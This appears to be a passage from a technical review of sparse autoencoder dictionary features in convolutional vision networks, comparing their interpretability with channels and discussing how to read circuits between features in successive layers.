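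| Sharma | ConvNeXt-Tiny | last stage | 49 positions | 8,192 | L1 | blurring and removal |
| Nakka | EfficientNet-B5 | last layer | all positions | 16,384 | L1 | removal and location |
| Rao and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50 | final vector | one | larger than the input | L1 | naming and classification |
| Mao and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50 and five others | every layer | one | 16 times the input | L1 | similarity to brain scans |

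As in InceptionV1, many dictionary features in these networks have a recognisable subject, while others mix several subjects or have no clear meaning.

None of these studies looks for curve detectors at orientations the channels leave out, or splits a known polysemantic channel into features, as Gorton did with the double-curve neuron. Most of them study the end of the network, where the activations mainly represent whole objects and their parts. Klindt and colleagues studied an early ResNet50 layer, but they asked how interpretable its directions are.

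Repeating the curve experiment would be straightforward. *Zoom In* reports curve-detecting neurons in several networks, including a ResNet, and Gorton's drawings could be used to test any of them. A ResNet layer has no branches, so a single dictionary would cover all its channels, avoiding one of the main weaknesses of the original experiment.

For the same reason, branch specialisation doesn't apply directly, but one could ask which blocks contribute to each feature. After the addition, the activation vector is roughly the sum of the stage's input and the corrections from all earlier blocks in that stage. Multiplying a feature's encoder weights by each of these terms would show how much each block raises or lowers the feature's activation. The result would be exact except where a ReLU had set a negative total to zero.

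## Are dictionary features more interpretable than channels?

Many dictionary features have a recognisable subject, but so do many channels. The curve neurons in mixed3b, for example, are clear without a dictionary. A list of clear features therefore can't show that an SAE improves on the network's own units, which would take a measure of interpretability that works for both.

### What counts as interpretable

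Researchers use the word for several properties of a unit, whether the unit is a channel, a dictionary feature or some other direction:

- It is *predictable* if a person who has seen some images that activate it can tell which new images will.
- It is *coherent* if the images that activate it most strongly look alike.
- It is *nameable* if it is active when some labelled concept is present and inactive otherwise.
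- It is *sensitive* if it responds to all images of the relevant kind, not just some of them.

A unit can have one of these properties and lack another. A feature for stripes may be easy to predict even though the images that activate it, such as a zebra, a shirt and a pedestrian crossing, don't look much alike. A feature that is active on one in ten tabby cats and on nothing else is coherent but not sensitive.

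The answer also depends on the observer. Zhang and colleagues, in their geometric account of SAEs, treat the set of inputs that activate a unit as a concept, so a unit is polysemantic only relative to the concepts people have. They cite Cammarata (2026), who argues that neurons that seem polysemantic often detect a single coherent pattern. If so, a better description would make some channels interpretable without a dictionary.

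### Predicting which image activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people can predict a unit's activations in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) took a similar approach in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. In Klindt and colleagues' description of the 2023 version, a participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it least. The participant then picks which of two new images seems more likely to activate the unit strongly. A unit's score is the percentage of participants who choose correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

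Participants don't have to name the pattern, so the test also works for patterns without a name. Researchers can make the test harder by choosing images with less extreme activations. The reference images can be photographs or feature visualisations, and people consistently did better with photographs.

The 2023 experiments cost $12,000, and the participants judged only channels. Klindt and colleagues therefore replaced the participants with a program based on LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look. LPIPS runs both images through another convolutional network, such as AlexNet, compares their feature maps at several layers and combines the differences using learned weights. The program picks the new image that most closely resembles one of the nine strongly activating images.

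For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the program's choices matched people's with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The match was best in early layers, as it was for CLIP's ResNet50 and InceptionV1. LPIPS is therefore a rough substitute for human judgments in the early layers of convolutional networks and a poorer one in later layers. But the human data contain no SAE features, so they can't be used to check whether the program's choices match people's for those features.

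Many units scored close to 100% on the automated test, which made them hard to compare. Klindt and colleagues therefore also defined an *interpretability index*, the average similarity between the five images that activate a unit most:

$$\mathrm{II}(u) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j<k} \mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here x₁ to x₅ are the five images, which form ten pairs. The index measures coherence rather than predictability.

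### Channels, SAE features and clusters in a ResNet50

The main comparison used a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Klindt and colleagues chose an early layer with 256 channels, where LPIPS is more reliable, and averaged each channel over all positions. They looked for more interpretable directions with PCA, NMF, k-means, an SAE and independent component analysis, which searches for statistically independent directions. They trained the SAE for 200 epochs on the averaged vectors of 50,000 images, trying several dictionary sizes and L1 penalty strengths.

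The SAE's directions scored higher than the channels, but k-means clusters scored higher still. The average was −0.0188 for the SAE in its best setting and −0.0159 for the clusters (closer to zero is better). The units are arbitrary, so the scores rank the methods but don't show how much more interpretable the clusters are. Using 128, 256 or 512 clusters made little difference.

This is direct evidence from a convolutional network that an SAE can improve on channels, but it is weaker evidence that k-means is better than an SAE, because the set-up favours k-means. Averaging over positions puts the SAE at a disadvantage by making its features less sparse. The index also gives higher scores to groups of images that are similar overall. k-means groups images whose whole activation vectors are alike, and LPIPS compares images using the activations of a similar kind of network, so images near the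 centre of a cluster are likely to count as similar. An SAE feature for stripes groups striped images that may have nothing else in common. The index would score it lower than a cluster of nearly identical pictures, even if the stripe feature were more useful for explaining the network. Another drawback of k-means is that it can't describe an image as a combination of patterns.

The automated prediction test also favoured clusters over channels, at every level of difficulty. Klindt and colleagues ran it with three measures of image similarity, based on average colour, LPIPS and whether two images had the same class. The improvement over channels was largest for colour and smallest for class. The clusters may therefore partly sort images by overall colour, such as by grouping images with a lot of blue sky or sea. This would make the clusters easy to predict, but wouldn't explain how a network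 recognises a ship.

### The same gap before training

Klindt and colleagues repeated the analysis on an untrained version of the network and found that k-means clusters were already more interpretable than channels. If superposition made the channels hard to interpret, one might expect better directions to appear only after training. Klindt and colleagues did not test the SAE on the untrained network.

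An untrained network has not learned to represent anything, so the gap must come from the photographs and the way convolutions respond to them. A random filter might respond to a mixture of blue and vertical edges, which makes its channel look polysemantic. But photographs of the sea still produce similar activation vectors, and k-means can group them. Some directions can therefore be more interpretable than channels even if the network has not packed features into too few channels.

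In the untrained network, colour best predicted which images would activate a channel or cluster, but after training, class labels became a better predictor. A fair test of a dictionary should therefore determine whether it improves on channels by more in a trained network than in an untrained one, and whether its features represent things the network had to learn.

Clusters also score higher than individual units in recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and in human brain scans. Klindt and colleagues take this as a sign that brains may use superposition too. Another possible explanation is that the test favours clusters, since they score higher in both trained and untrained networks as well.

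### InceptionV1 and a network that plays Sokoban

The evidence from InceptionV1 consists of examples, such as the split neurons and the missing curve detectors. Gorton inspected images from each feature's whole activation range, which is a stricter test than inspecting only the five images that activate it most.

However, people already found several of the neurons Gorton examined hard to classify, and almost any new set of directions will contain some that are clearer than those neurons. Comparing the dictionary with the channels as a whole requires also checking what happens to the clear neurons. If an SAE split a clear curve neuron into several features that were harder to describe, that would count against the SAE.

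By contrast, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that SAEs added little, because the interpretable features were already present as single channels. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The network has three convolutional layers of 32 channels each, which it applies three times before every move. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the 32 channel values at each square of the 10 by 10 board, then selected SAEs that explained more than 90% of the variance and had features that looked interpretable.

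A later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), supports this. It found that many channels directly represent the network's tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later in the level. Earlier work trained separate classifiers on the activations to extract the network's plan, but researchers can now read the plan from these channels.

Sokoban is much simpler than ImageNet, though. The board contains only walls, floor, boxes, targets and the player, who can move in four directions. Thirty-two channels may be enough to give each important feature its own channel. If dictionaries help mainly by undoing superposition, they should help least in a network like this, so the result doesn't conflict with Gorton's. It shows that a convolutional network's channels can be the right units of analysis, and that researchers should check them before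 training an SAE.

### Scores that disagree

Recent evaluations of vision SAEs mostly use transformers, so their results can't be applied directly to convolutional networks. They are still relevant because the same scores could be used on a ResNet or InceptionV1, and those scores have problems.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested SAEs on three transformers: DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP. They adapted the *autointerpretability score* from work on language models:

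1. Divide each image into 16 patches and have a captioning model describe each patch.
2. Show a language model the captions from five images that strongly activate a feature, along with the feature's activation on each patch, and ask for an explanation.
3. Give a language model the explanation and the captions from ten other images, five of which strongly activate the feature, and ask it to predict the activations.
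4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

This is an automated version of the prediction test, but it relies on captions, so a clear visual pattern can get a low score if the captions miss it. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so it does depend on what is in the patches. In a small user study, people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), but the study covered only two features and 14 usable images.

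They also calculated a *monosemanticity score*, which Pach and colleagues had introduced for vision-language models. Like the interpretability index, it measures whether the images that activate a feature are similar, but it uses all images instead of the top five. Chiaburu and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq l} a_i\, a_l\, s_{il}$$

where n is the number of images, a_i is the feature's activation on image i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and s_il is the similarity of images i and l according to another network.

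The two scores rank the SAEs differently. Each SAE had 12,288 features, and the table shows averages over the three transformers and three image datasets. The *matching pursuit* SAE chooses features one at a time, always taking the one that best fits what those already chosen leave unexplained.

| SAE | Features active per patch | Monosemanticity score | Autointerpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
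| L1 | about 6,100 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | about 100 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single score is enough to establish that a vision SAE is interpretable. That seems right, but the formula for the monosemanticity score probably explains part of the disagreement. It divides by the number of all image pairs, including those on which the feature is inactive. A feature that is fully active on 1% of images, all of them identical, therefore scores only about 0.01², or 0.0001. A feature that is fully active on every image, with an average similarity of 0.1, scores 0.1, a thousand times higher. Dividing by the sum of the weights a_i a_l instead would give scores of 1 and 0.1. In all nine combinations of transformer and dataset, the SAE with the largest number of active features had the highest monosemanticity score and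 the one with the smallest number had the lowest.

The table also shows that two of the three SAEs were hardly sparse. The vectors had at most 768 entries, so an SAE that uses thousands of features per vector can reconstruct them well without splitting them into meaningful parts. The low autointerpretability scores for TopK may be weak evidence about Bozoukov's SAEs for InceptionV1, which use 32 features at a time.

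### Controls with random dictionaries

A good interpretability score should be higher for a trained SAE than for a random one. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, checked this on the transformer versions of CLIP and DINOv2. They compared trained SAEs against both an SAE with random weights and random activations. The transformers were trained in every case, so this control differs from Klindt and colleagues' test of an untrained network.

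The average monosemanticity score was nearly the same for all three. Another common score, which measures how well an SAE preserves the relations between neighbouring vectors, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Researchers who report only such scores could mistake an untrained dictionary for a good one.

Klotz and colleagues propose measuring whether features match concepts that people have labelled, such as "striped belly" in photographs of birds. For each concept, they look for a feature with a high F1 score, which combines precision (the share of images activating the feature that show the concept) and recall (the share of images showing the concept that activate the feature). They also allow up to three features to represent a concept together, in case the SAE has split it. Trained SAEs clearly beat random ones on this measure.

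Even so, a feature that responds to reeds can match "striped belly" because striped birds tend to sit in reeds. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a photograph, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, while keeping the rest the same. Features matched to spots should then switch on, and those matched to a plain breast should switch off. Their score is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the second. It was close to zero for untrained SAEs and random activations.

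Larger dictionaries contain more chance matches, so even untrained SAEs scored higher with more features. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. On the bird photographs, the corrected score for how well TopK SAE features matched the labels kept rising up to 2,048 features. The score on edited images, which measures how reliably features respond when the attribute itself changes, peaked at a smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply.

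Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a stricter control. They restricted either the SAE's feature directions or its activation patterns to random values, rather than making the whole SAE random. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also scored close to fully trained SAEs at predicting labels from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and at changing the model's behaviour by editing features (0.73 against 0.72). These tests are standard in work on language models, and the result would need repeating on a convolutional network.

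The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. If an SAE has random directions but can still learn when to activate its features, those features may respond to recognisable inputs. A person who looks only at activating examples would find them interpretable, even though their directions are unrelated to how the network represents anything. Korznikov and colleagues also trained four types of SAE on synthetic data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

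Some evidence suggests that directions in convolutional networks differ in interpretability. *Feature Visualization* reported that random directions in InceptionV1 looked interpretable less often than channels did. Klindt and colleagues found that the interpretability index in ResNet50 fell strongly for directions halfway between two cluster centres. Neither result compares a trained SAE with a partly random one.

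### What top images hide

The interpretability index uses five images out of 50,000, so it can easily miss a unit's weaker responses to other things. This error can favour either channels or SAE features. Suppose a channel responds to curves with activations of up to 10 and to fur with activations of up to 6. Its top images all show curves, so it looks monosemantic, although half of the images that activate it may show fur. If an SAE separated the curves from the fur, the new curve feature would have the same top images as the channel, so the index would be the same despite the real improvement.

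Judging a dictionary feature only by the images that activate it most can make it look more interpretable than it is. A feature might respond strongly to curves and weakly to a dozen other patterns, yet it would appear to detect only curves. Neuroscientists have met this problem in the so-called face cells of monkeys. Vinken and colleagues concluded that the images that activate these cells most give an incomplete picture, and that the cells represent objects in general.

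Heatmaps can also mislead when a feature is most active far from the part of the image that caused the activation. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found such features in a CLIP transformer in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. One feature, which they called "despair", was most active on an empty patch of floor, but spilled pills elsewhere in the image caused the activation. In the layer where this was most common, it affected about 14 of the 100 features they inspected.

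Transformers use self-attention, which can move information between any two parts of an image. A convolutional unit can depend only on its receptive field, so a heatmap for mixed3b is more trustworthy than one for a transformer. But from mixed4b on, the receptive field can cover the whole image, so a strong activation at one position doesn't prove that the pattern is there. Han and colleagues trace each activation back to the pixels that caused it, and the same approach would work for a convolutional network.

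### Sparse units and chosen examples

Dictionary features are usually active less often than channels, and this alone can make them look more interpretable. Suppose a channel is active on half of all images and a feature on 1%. In the human test, the feature's strongly activating images contain its pattern and its least activating images don't, so the choice is easy. The channel's images may differ only in degree, which makes the choice harder even if the channel has a single meaning, such as brightness.

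The advantage reverses when the test uses images from the middle of the activation range. A sparse feature has zero activation on the middle image, as it does on almost all the others, so there is nothing to recognise.

Scores based on labelled concepts have a similar problem. Klotz and colleagues count a feature as active whenever it is above zero. A channel from an early convolutional layer, averaged over hundreds of positions, would be above zero for almost every image, so it would match almost no concept. Raising its threshold until it was active on 1% of images would make the comparison fair. If the channel then matched a single concept as well as the feature did, sparsity would explain the original difference in scores. If the channel's top 1% of images still mixed cat faces with car fronts, while the feature's showed only cats, the dictionary would have separated concepts that a threshold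 can't.

Selection is harder to notice. If 10% of channels and 10% of features in mixed3b look clear, a researcher can choose from 48 clear channels or, at an expansion factor of 8, from 384 clear features. A page of the best features will then look better than a page of the best channels, even though features and channels are equally good on average. Taufeeque and colleagues partly chose their SAEs by how interpretable the features looked, and Sharma picked eight features out of 8,192 by hand.

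Selection can also affect a score, as an experiment by Klindt and colleagues shows. They put the channels of their ResNet50 layer on the same scale, added the activations of every pair, and calculated how much the sum's index exceeded that of the better channel. Most pairs got worse, but many improved, and the least interpretable channels gained most from their best partner. Features spread over several channels could explain this, but so could selection. Each channel had 255 possible partners, and the index depends on just five images, so the best partner would probably raise it even if all the differences were due to chance. Channels that scored low by chance would gain the most. Choosing partners on half of the images and scoring them on the other half would remove this effect.

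### Features that miss similar images

Activating examples don't show which inputs a feature fails to respond to. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured such failures in SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B. They gave another language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the feature.

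Most features did well, but among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched texts don't explain these failures, because human judges who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Larger dictionaries also had lower average sensitivity in all seven types of SAE that Tian and colleagues tested.

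One cause is *absorption*, in which a general feature fails to respond to inputs that activate a more specific one. The general and furry boundary detectors in Gorton's mixed3b dictionary may be an example. If so, both would have coherent top images, but anyone who used the general feature to find boundaries would miss the furry ones.

Dictionary features could therefore be less sensitive than the channels they replace. A curve neuron that responds to every curve near its preferred orientation may be more useful than five features that each respond to some of those curves under conditions nobody can state. Sensitivity to curves would be fairly easy to measure in a convolutional network, because researchers can draw as many curves as they like. For fur or dog heads, they could generate edited photographs, as Klotz and colleagues did for birds.

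### A fair comparison

The whole of mixed3b would be a good place to compare channels with features, because the Circuits researchers have catalogued its neurons and LPIPS agrees best with people in early layers. The test could work as follows:

1. Train several SAEs from different random starting points, using single positions instead of averages.
2. Choose channels and dictionary features at random, leaving out only those that are never active. Add k-means clusters, channels with raised thresholds, and features from partly random SAEs.
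3. Set the thresholds so that all units are active equally often, and choose images from several levels of activation.
4. Ask people to predict which new images activate each unit, without telling them what kind of unit it is.
5. Test sensitivity on drawn or edited images that contain the pattern.
6. Repeat the comparison on an InceptionV1 with random weights.

Weighting each unit by how much it contributes to the layer's activity would also help. Otherwise, hundreds of clear but rarely used features could outweigh a few confusing ones that account for most of that activity. Studies also need to report the reconstruction error, because a dictionary can look interpretable by leaving out whatever is hard to interpret.

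A study would need about 900 independent judgements for each kind of unit, a manageable number, to distinguish reliably between success rates of 80% and 85%. It would be better to spread the judgements over several hundred units than to collect many on a few, since answers about the same unit tend to agree.

If SAE features beat the channels but only matched the partly random SAEs, the trained directions would have added nothing that people can see. If channels with raised thresholds did as well as SAE features, sparsity would explain the advantage. If the advantage were just as large in the network with random weights, it would come from the photographs and not from anything InceptionV1 had learned. The case for the dictionary would be strongest if its features beat all these alternatives in the trained network and still responded to new examples of the same pattern.

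## Reading circuits between features in successive layers

Polysemantic channels make a network's weights hard to read, because the weights between two such channels mix several connections. Dictionary features might separate these connections, but the network has no weights between dictionary features, so researchers have to approximate them.

### How neurons build a curve

The best-documented circuit between neurons leads to the curve detectors of mixed3b. *Curve Circuits* reverse engineered it from the weights. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Gabor filters first combine into rough line detectors called proto-lines. Proto-lines then combine into detectors for lines and small early curves, which together form the full curve detectors. At each step, a detector has positive weights from simpler detectors that lie along its tangent, matching its direction at that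 point.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues show the 5×5 grid of weights from an early curve neuron to a full curve neuron of the same orientation. The positive weights trace the curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. If the early neuron prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that fits the early neuron better.

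In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compare four curve neurons whose orientations are 90 degrees apart. The pattern of weights rotates with the neuron's orientation, so understanding one circuit largely explains the others. They chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing, so the rest of the family is probably messier. They also trace the curve neurons' connections into mixed4a, where the curves combine to form large circle detectors and "evolute" detectors, which respond to curves facing away from a centre.

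The hand-built network is strong evidence that this account describes a working algorithm. One of the researchers set its roughly 50,000 parameters without looking at the original weights, and it detected curves. If the account were wrong, the network probably wouldn't have worked. But unlike InceptionV1, it wasn't robust to changes in colour and texture. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights in InceptionV1 whose role they don't understand, and some of these may provide that robustness.

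Another way to find a circuit is to prune weights, keeping those that preserve a channel's activations. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) did this for a channel that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders. Pruning for each kind of image separately gave two distinct subcircuits. As a control, pruning for two random halves of the same images gave subcircuits that overlapped heavily. A circle detector had separate subcircuits for arcs at different rotations, but a shared one for arcs of the same rotation at different sizes.

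### The weight between two dictionary features

Suppose there is one SAE on a lower layer and one on the layer above. At position p, the lower SAE describes the activation vector as

$$x(p) = b + \sum_i f_i(p)\,d_i + \varepsilon(p)$$

where ε is the reconstruction error. Let K(Δ) be the matrix of convolution weights at spatial offset Δ, with one row per upper channel and one column per lower channel. Before its ReLU, the upper layer computes

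$$y(p) = c + \sum_\Delta K(\Delta)\,x(p+\Delta)$$

Feature j of the upper SAE multiplies the upper layer's vector by its encoder direction e_j. Ignoring the ReLU and the error for now, we can substitute the first equation into the second:

$$e_j \cdot y(p) = \text{constant} + \sum_i \sum_\Delta \big[e_j^{\top} K(\Delta)\, d_i\big]\, f_i(p+\Delta)$$

The number in square brackets is the weight from lower feature i to upper feature j at offset Δ. The formula uses feature i's decoder direction, because that is what feature i adds to the activation vector, and feature j's encoder direction, because that determines what activates feature j. For each pair of features, a 3×3 convolution gives nine such weights, which form a small spatial kernel. Olah and colleagues define the weight between two directions in the same way, so their definition already allowed for units other than single neurons.

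For example, suppose both layers have two channels. A lower feature for horizontal lines has the decoder direction d = (0.6, 0.8), and an upper feature for arches has the encoder direction e = (1, −0.5). At the top centre and bottom centre of a 3×3 window, the convolution weights are

$$K_{\text{top}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_{\text{bottom}} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

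For the top, K multiplied by d is (1.1, −0.2), and the weight is 1 × 1.1 − 0.5 × (−0.2) = 1.2. For the bottom, K multiplied by d is (−0.7, 0.2), and the weight is −0.8. If the matrices at the other seven offsets give the remaining entries, the kernel from "line" to "arch" might be:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

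An arch is horizontal at its top, so a line there excites the arch feature. A line across the bottom inhibits it, since an arch is open at the bottom. A line of strength 1 that fills the top row contributes 2.2, and adding the constant of −1 gives the arch feature an activation of 1.2. A second line across the bottom row subtracts 1.4 and switches the feature off.

Now suppose the lower dictionary also has a fur feature with the direction (1, 0), which shares the first channel with the line feature. This channel has non-zero weights to both upper channels at the top and bottom centre, but those weights cancel for the arch feature (0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 at the top). The fur feature therefore has no connection to the arch feature at these offsets, which isn't apparent from the weights between channels alone.

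### Too many weights to read

Bozoukov's dictionaries for mixed4b and mixed4c have 8,192 features each, which makes 67 million feature pairs. With a 5×5 window, that is 1.7 billion weights. Mixed4c itself has only about half a million parameters, so most of these feature weights can't be independent facts about the network.

Only the connections between active features matter for a particular image. With 32 active features per position, a 5×5 window contains at most 800 active lower-layer features, which can contribute to 32 active upper-layer features through at most 25,600 connections. That is still too many to read, so a researcher has to rank them.

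It is better to rank connections by their average contribution than by weight alone. The contribution is the weight multiplied by the lower feature's activation, averaged over images where the upper feature is active. Weight alone can mislead because doubling a feature's decoder direction and halving its activation doubles its weights without changing what the network does. A large weight also has no effect if the two features never occur at the right distance from each other.

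### Where the formula stops being exact

The formula ignores the ReLU applied to the activations before they reach the upper SAE. In the example, a line at the top centre produces (1.1, −0.2) in the upper layer, assuming the layer's own constants are zero. The ReLU changes this to (1.1, 0), so the arch feature gets 1.1 instead of the formula's 1.2.

The difference is much larger for inhibition. A line at the bottom centre alone produces (−0.7, 0.2), which the ReLU changes to (0, 0.2), so the arch feature gets only −0.1 instead of −0.8. But if there is already a line at the top, adding the one at the bottom changes the result from 1.1 to 0.4, a drop of 0.7. The effect of a negative weight therefore depends on whether something else is activating the same channels. For a particular image, one can account for this by using only the upper channels that are active:

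$$w_{ji}(\Delta, p) = e_j^{\top} M(p)\, K(\Delta)\, d_i$$

Here M(p) has a 1 on its diagonal for each active channel and 0 everywhere else. The drawback is that the weight now varies between positions and images.

The 3×3 and 5×5 branches of an Inception layer have another ReLU after the 1×1 *bottleneck*, which reduces the number of channels. Olah and colleagues multiply the bottleneck's weights by those of the convolution that follows and treat the result as a single convolution. They acknowledge that this ignores the ReLU in between, so the published curve circuits already use this approximation. The bottleneck also discards information. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, it reduces 256 channels to 32, so two mixed3a features that differ only in what the bottleneck discards have identical weights to every feature computed in that branch.

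Some pairs of layers in InceptionV1 also have other operations between them:

| Connection | Operations besides convolution and the final ReLU |
|---|---|
| conv2d0 to conv2d1 | max pooling, normalisation |
| conv2d1 to conv2d2 | none |
| conv2d2 to mixed3a | normalisation, max pooling, bottlenecks |
| mixed3a to mixed3b | bottlenecks |
| mixed3b to mixed4a | max pooling, bottlenecks |
| mixed4a to mixed4e, each step | bottlenecks |
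| mixed4e to mixed5a | max pooling, bottlenecks |
| mixed5a to mixed5b | bottlenecks |

(Each mixed layer also has its own pooling branch.)

Max pooling takes the largest value of each channel separately, so the pooled vector can combine values from different positions. As with averaging, a snout at one position and an ear at the next can then produce the same vector as a car. The lower dictionary's features correctly identify the snout and the ear, but the next layer receives the pooled vector. If the lower SAE were trained on the pooled feature map, it would describe that input more accurately.

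Local response normalisation makes a feature's effect on the next layer depend on what else is active. The batch normalisation in most ResNets is easier to handle because, after training, it only multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another, and one can include both in K and c. But a ResNet's shortcut adds e_j · d_i to the weight at offset zero, so a large weight there may only mean that a feature has passed through the block unchanged.

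The reconstruction error ε also passes through the convolution and contributes e_jᵀK(Δ)ε(p + Δ) to feature j. If this term is large, the lower features explain only part of the upper feature's activation. A circuit diagram can include the error as a separate input so that its contribution is at least visible.

### What the weights could add about the missing curve detectors

The connection from mixed3a to mixed3b has no pooling or normalisation outside the branches, so it would be a good place to try the formula on Gorton's new curve features. One could calculate the weights connecting the early curves in mixed3a to these features and look for the tangent pattern at the missing orientation.

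The formula for a feature's kernels is linear in its encoder e_j, so if the encoder is the average of two curve neurons, the kernels are exactly the average of theirs. On a 5×5 grid, a blend of two arcs could look much like one arc at the orientation between them, so finding what looks like a single arc wouldn't be enough to rule out a blend.

A better test would calculate kernels using only the encoder weights on channels other than the ten known curve neurons. If these kernels also follow the tangent of a curve at the missing orientation, the other channels are built from pieces of that curve. If they show no such pattern, the SAE may use those channels only because they tend to be active in the same photographs. This test concerns how mixed3a produces the feature, so it would complement the proposed intervention on mixed4a, which concerns what later layers do with it.

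Gorton doesn't report any circuits in the early-vision paper, but mentions feature-based circuit analysis in language models as a promising direction.

### Ablation, gradients and transcoders

A researcher can also measure a connection on real images instead of multiplying weights. *Ablation* removes a lower feature by subtracting f_i d_i from the activation vector, or replaces its activation with a typical value. The researcher then runs the next layer again and records how much the upper feature changes. The measured change includes the effects of every ReLU, pooling step and normalisation between the two features.

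Ablating features one at a time takes one run per feature, and a single image has up to 6,272 active features in Bozoukov's mixed4b dictionary (32 at each of 196 positions). It can also miss connections. If two lower features are each enough to keep an upper feature off, removing either one alone has no effect.

*Gradient attribution* is faster. It estimates the contribution of a lower feature as

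$$f_i(p+\Delta)\,\frac{\partial f_j(p)}{\partial f_i(p+\Delta)}$$

A single backward pass gives the derivatives of feature j with respect to all lower features. If feature j is active and only a convolution and a ReLU separate the layers, each derivative equals the corrected weight w_ji(Δ, p) above. The estimated effect of removing a lower feature is accurate as long as the removal doesn't switch any channel on or off. When feature j is inactive, its derivatives are zero, so one has to differentiate its value before the encoder's threshold to find out what inhibited it.

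Researchers often use gradients to select promising connections and then test them by ablation. Both methods give results for particular images, so researchers need many images to tell whether a connection holds generally.

A *transcoder* replaces the layer with a sparse network that is easier to read. An SAE reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder takes the layer's input and predicts its output. For a convolutional layer, its code could be

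$$g_k(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\Delta v_k(\Delta)\cdot x(p+\Delta) + a_k\Big)$$

A linear decoder would then predict the layer's output vector from the few active g_k. The weight from lower SAE feature i to transcoder feature k is v_k(Δ) · d_i. This weight is the same for every image because no ReLU or bottleneck lies between the two features.

That makes transcoders attractive for Inception's mixed layers, which each contain several bottlenecks. But a transcoder may predict the right output by a different calculation from the network's, and its circuits would then describe the transcoder, not InceptionV1. It would also take a lot of compute, because with a 5×5 window over mixed4b each feature has 12,800 input weights, compared with 512 for an ordinary SAE. Transcoders come from work on language models, and neither Gorton's early-vision paper nor Bozoukov's paper uses one.

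### From left-facing animals to dog legs

Bozoukov searched for circuits with a form of ablation:

1. Choose a feature and find the activation vector most related to it.
2. Remove that vector and run the next layer.
3. Find the activation vector in the next layer that changes most.
4. Compare this vector with the next layer's dictionary directions by cosine similarity, and take the closest feature as the next link in the circuit.

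The published example starts with two mixed4b features, one for animals facing left and one for animals facing right. Both lead to a single feature in mixed4c, which leads to three mixed4d features, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dog legs.

The first step resembles a circuit of neurons that *Zoom In* describes in InceptionV1. The network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways over three layers, then combines them into neurons that respond to both, which Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases". The two pathways also inhibit each other, and the weights have a sensible layout. For example, heads excite the neurons for a head with a neck only on the correct side. Bozoukov doesn't report whether the left-facing and right-facing features inhibit each other, which would be a useful check.

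The evidence for the individual links is weak. Removing a whole activation vector removes all 32 features active at that position, so the effect may come from any of them. The method also doesn't distinguish excitation from inhibition, since it selects the largest change in either direction.

The cosine comparison always produces a closest feature, even when none fits well. Among 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match to a given vector would have a similarity of about 0.17. Real activation vectors tend to share a large component, so chance matches could be much closer. Bozoukov does not report the similarities or the size of the ablation effects, and does not compare the ablations with removing an unrelated vector.

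The meaning of the middle feature is also uncertain. The figure's caption describes it as a detector of animal faces, while the text describes it as a detector of animals near the bottom of the image. Both descriptions could be true, but they suggest different explanations for why the feature leads to dog legs. Testing the feature on images with animal faces at various heights would help to distinguish between them.

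Bozoukov takes the chain as evidence that animal features become more general from mixed4b to mixed4c and then more specific in mixed4d. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the chain contains only six of the roughly 25,000 features in the three dictionaries. Bozoukov also suggests that features shared by mixed4b and mixed4c may be related by something like the "copy gate" found in language models. If so, a mixed4b feature should have a large positive weight to its counterpart in mixed4c at offset zero, and small weights to most other mixed4c features.

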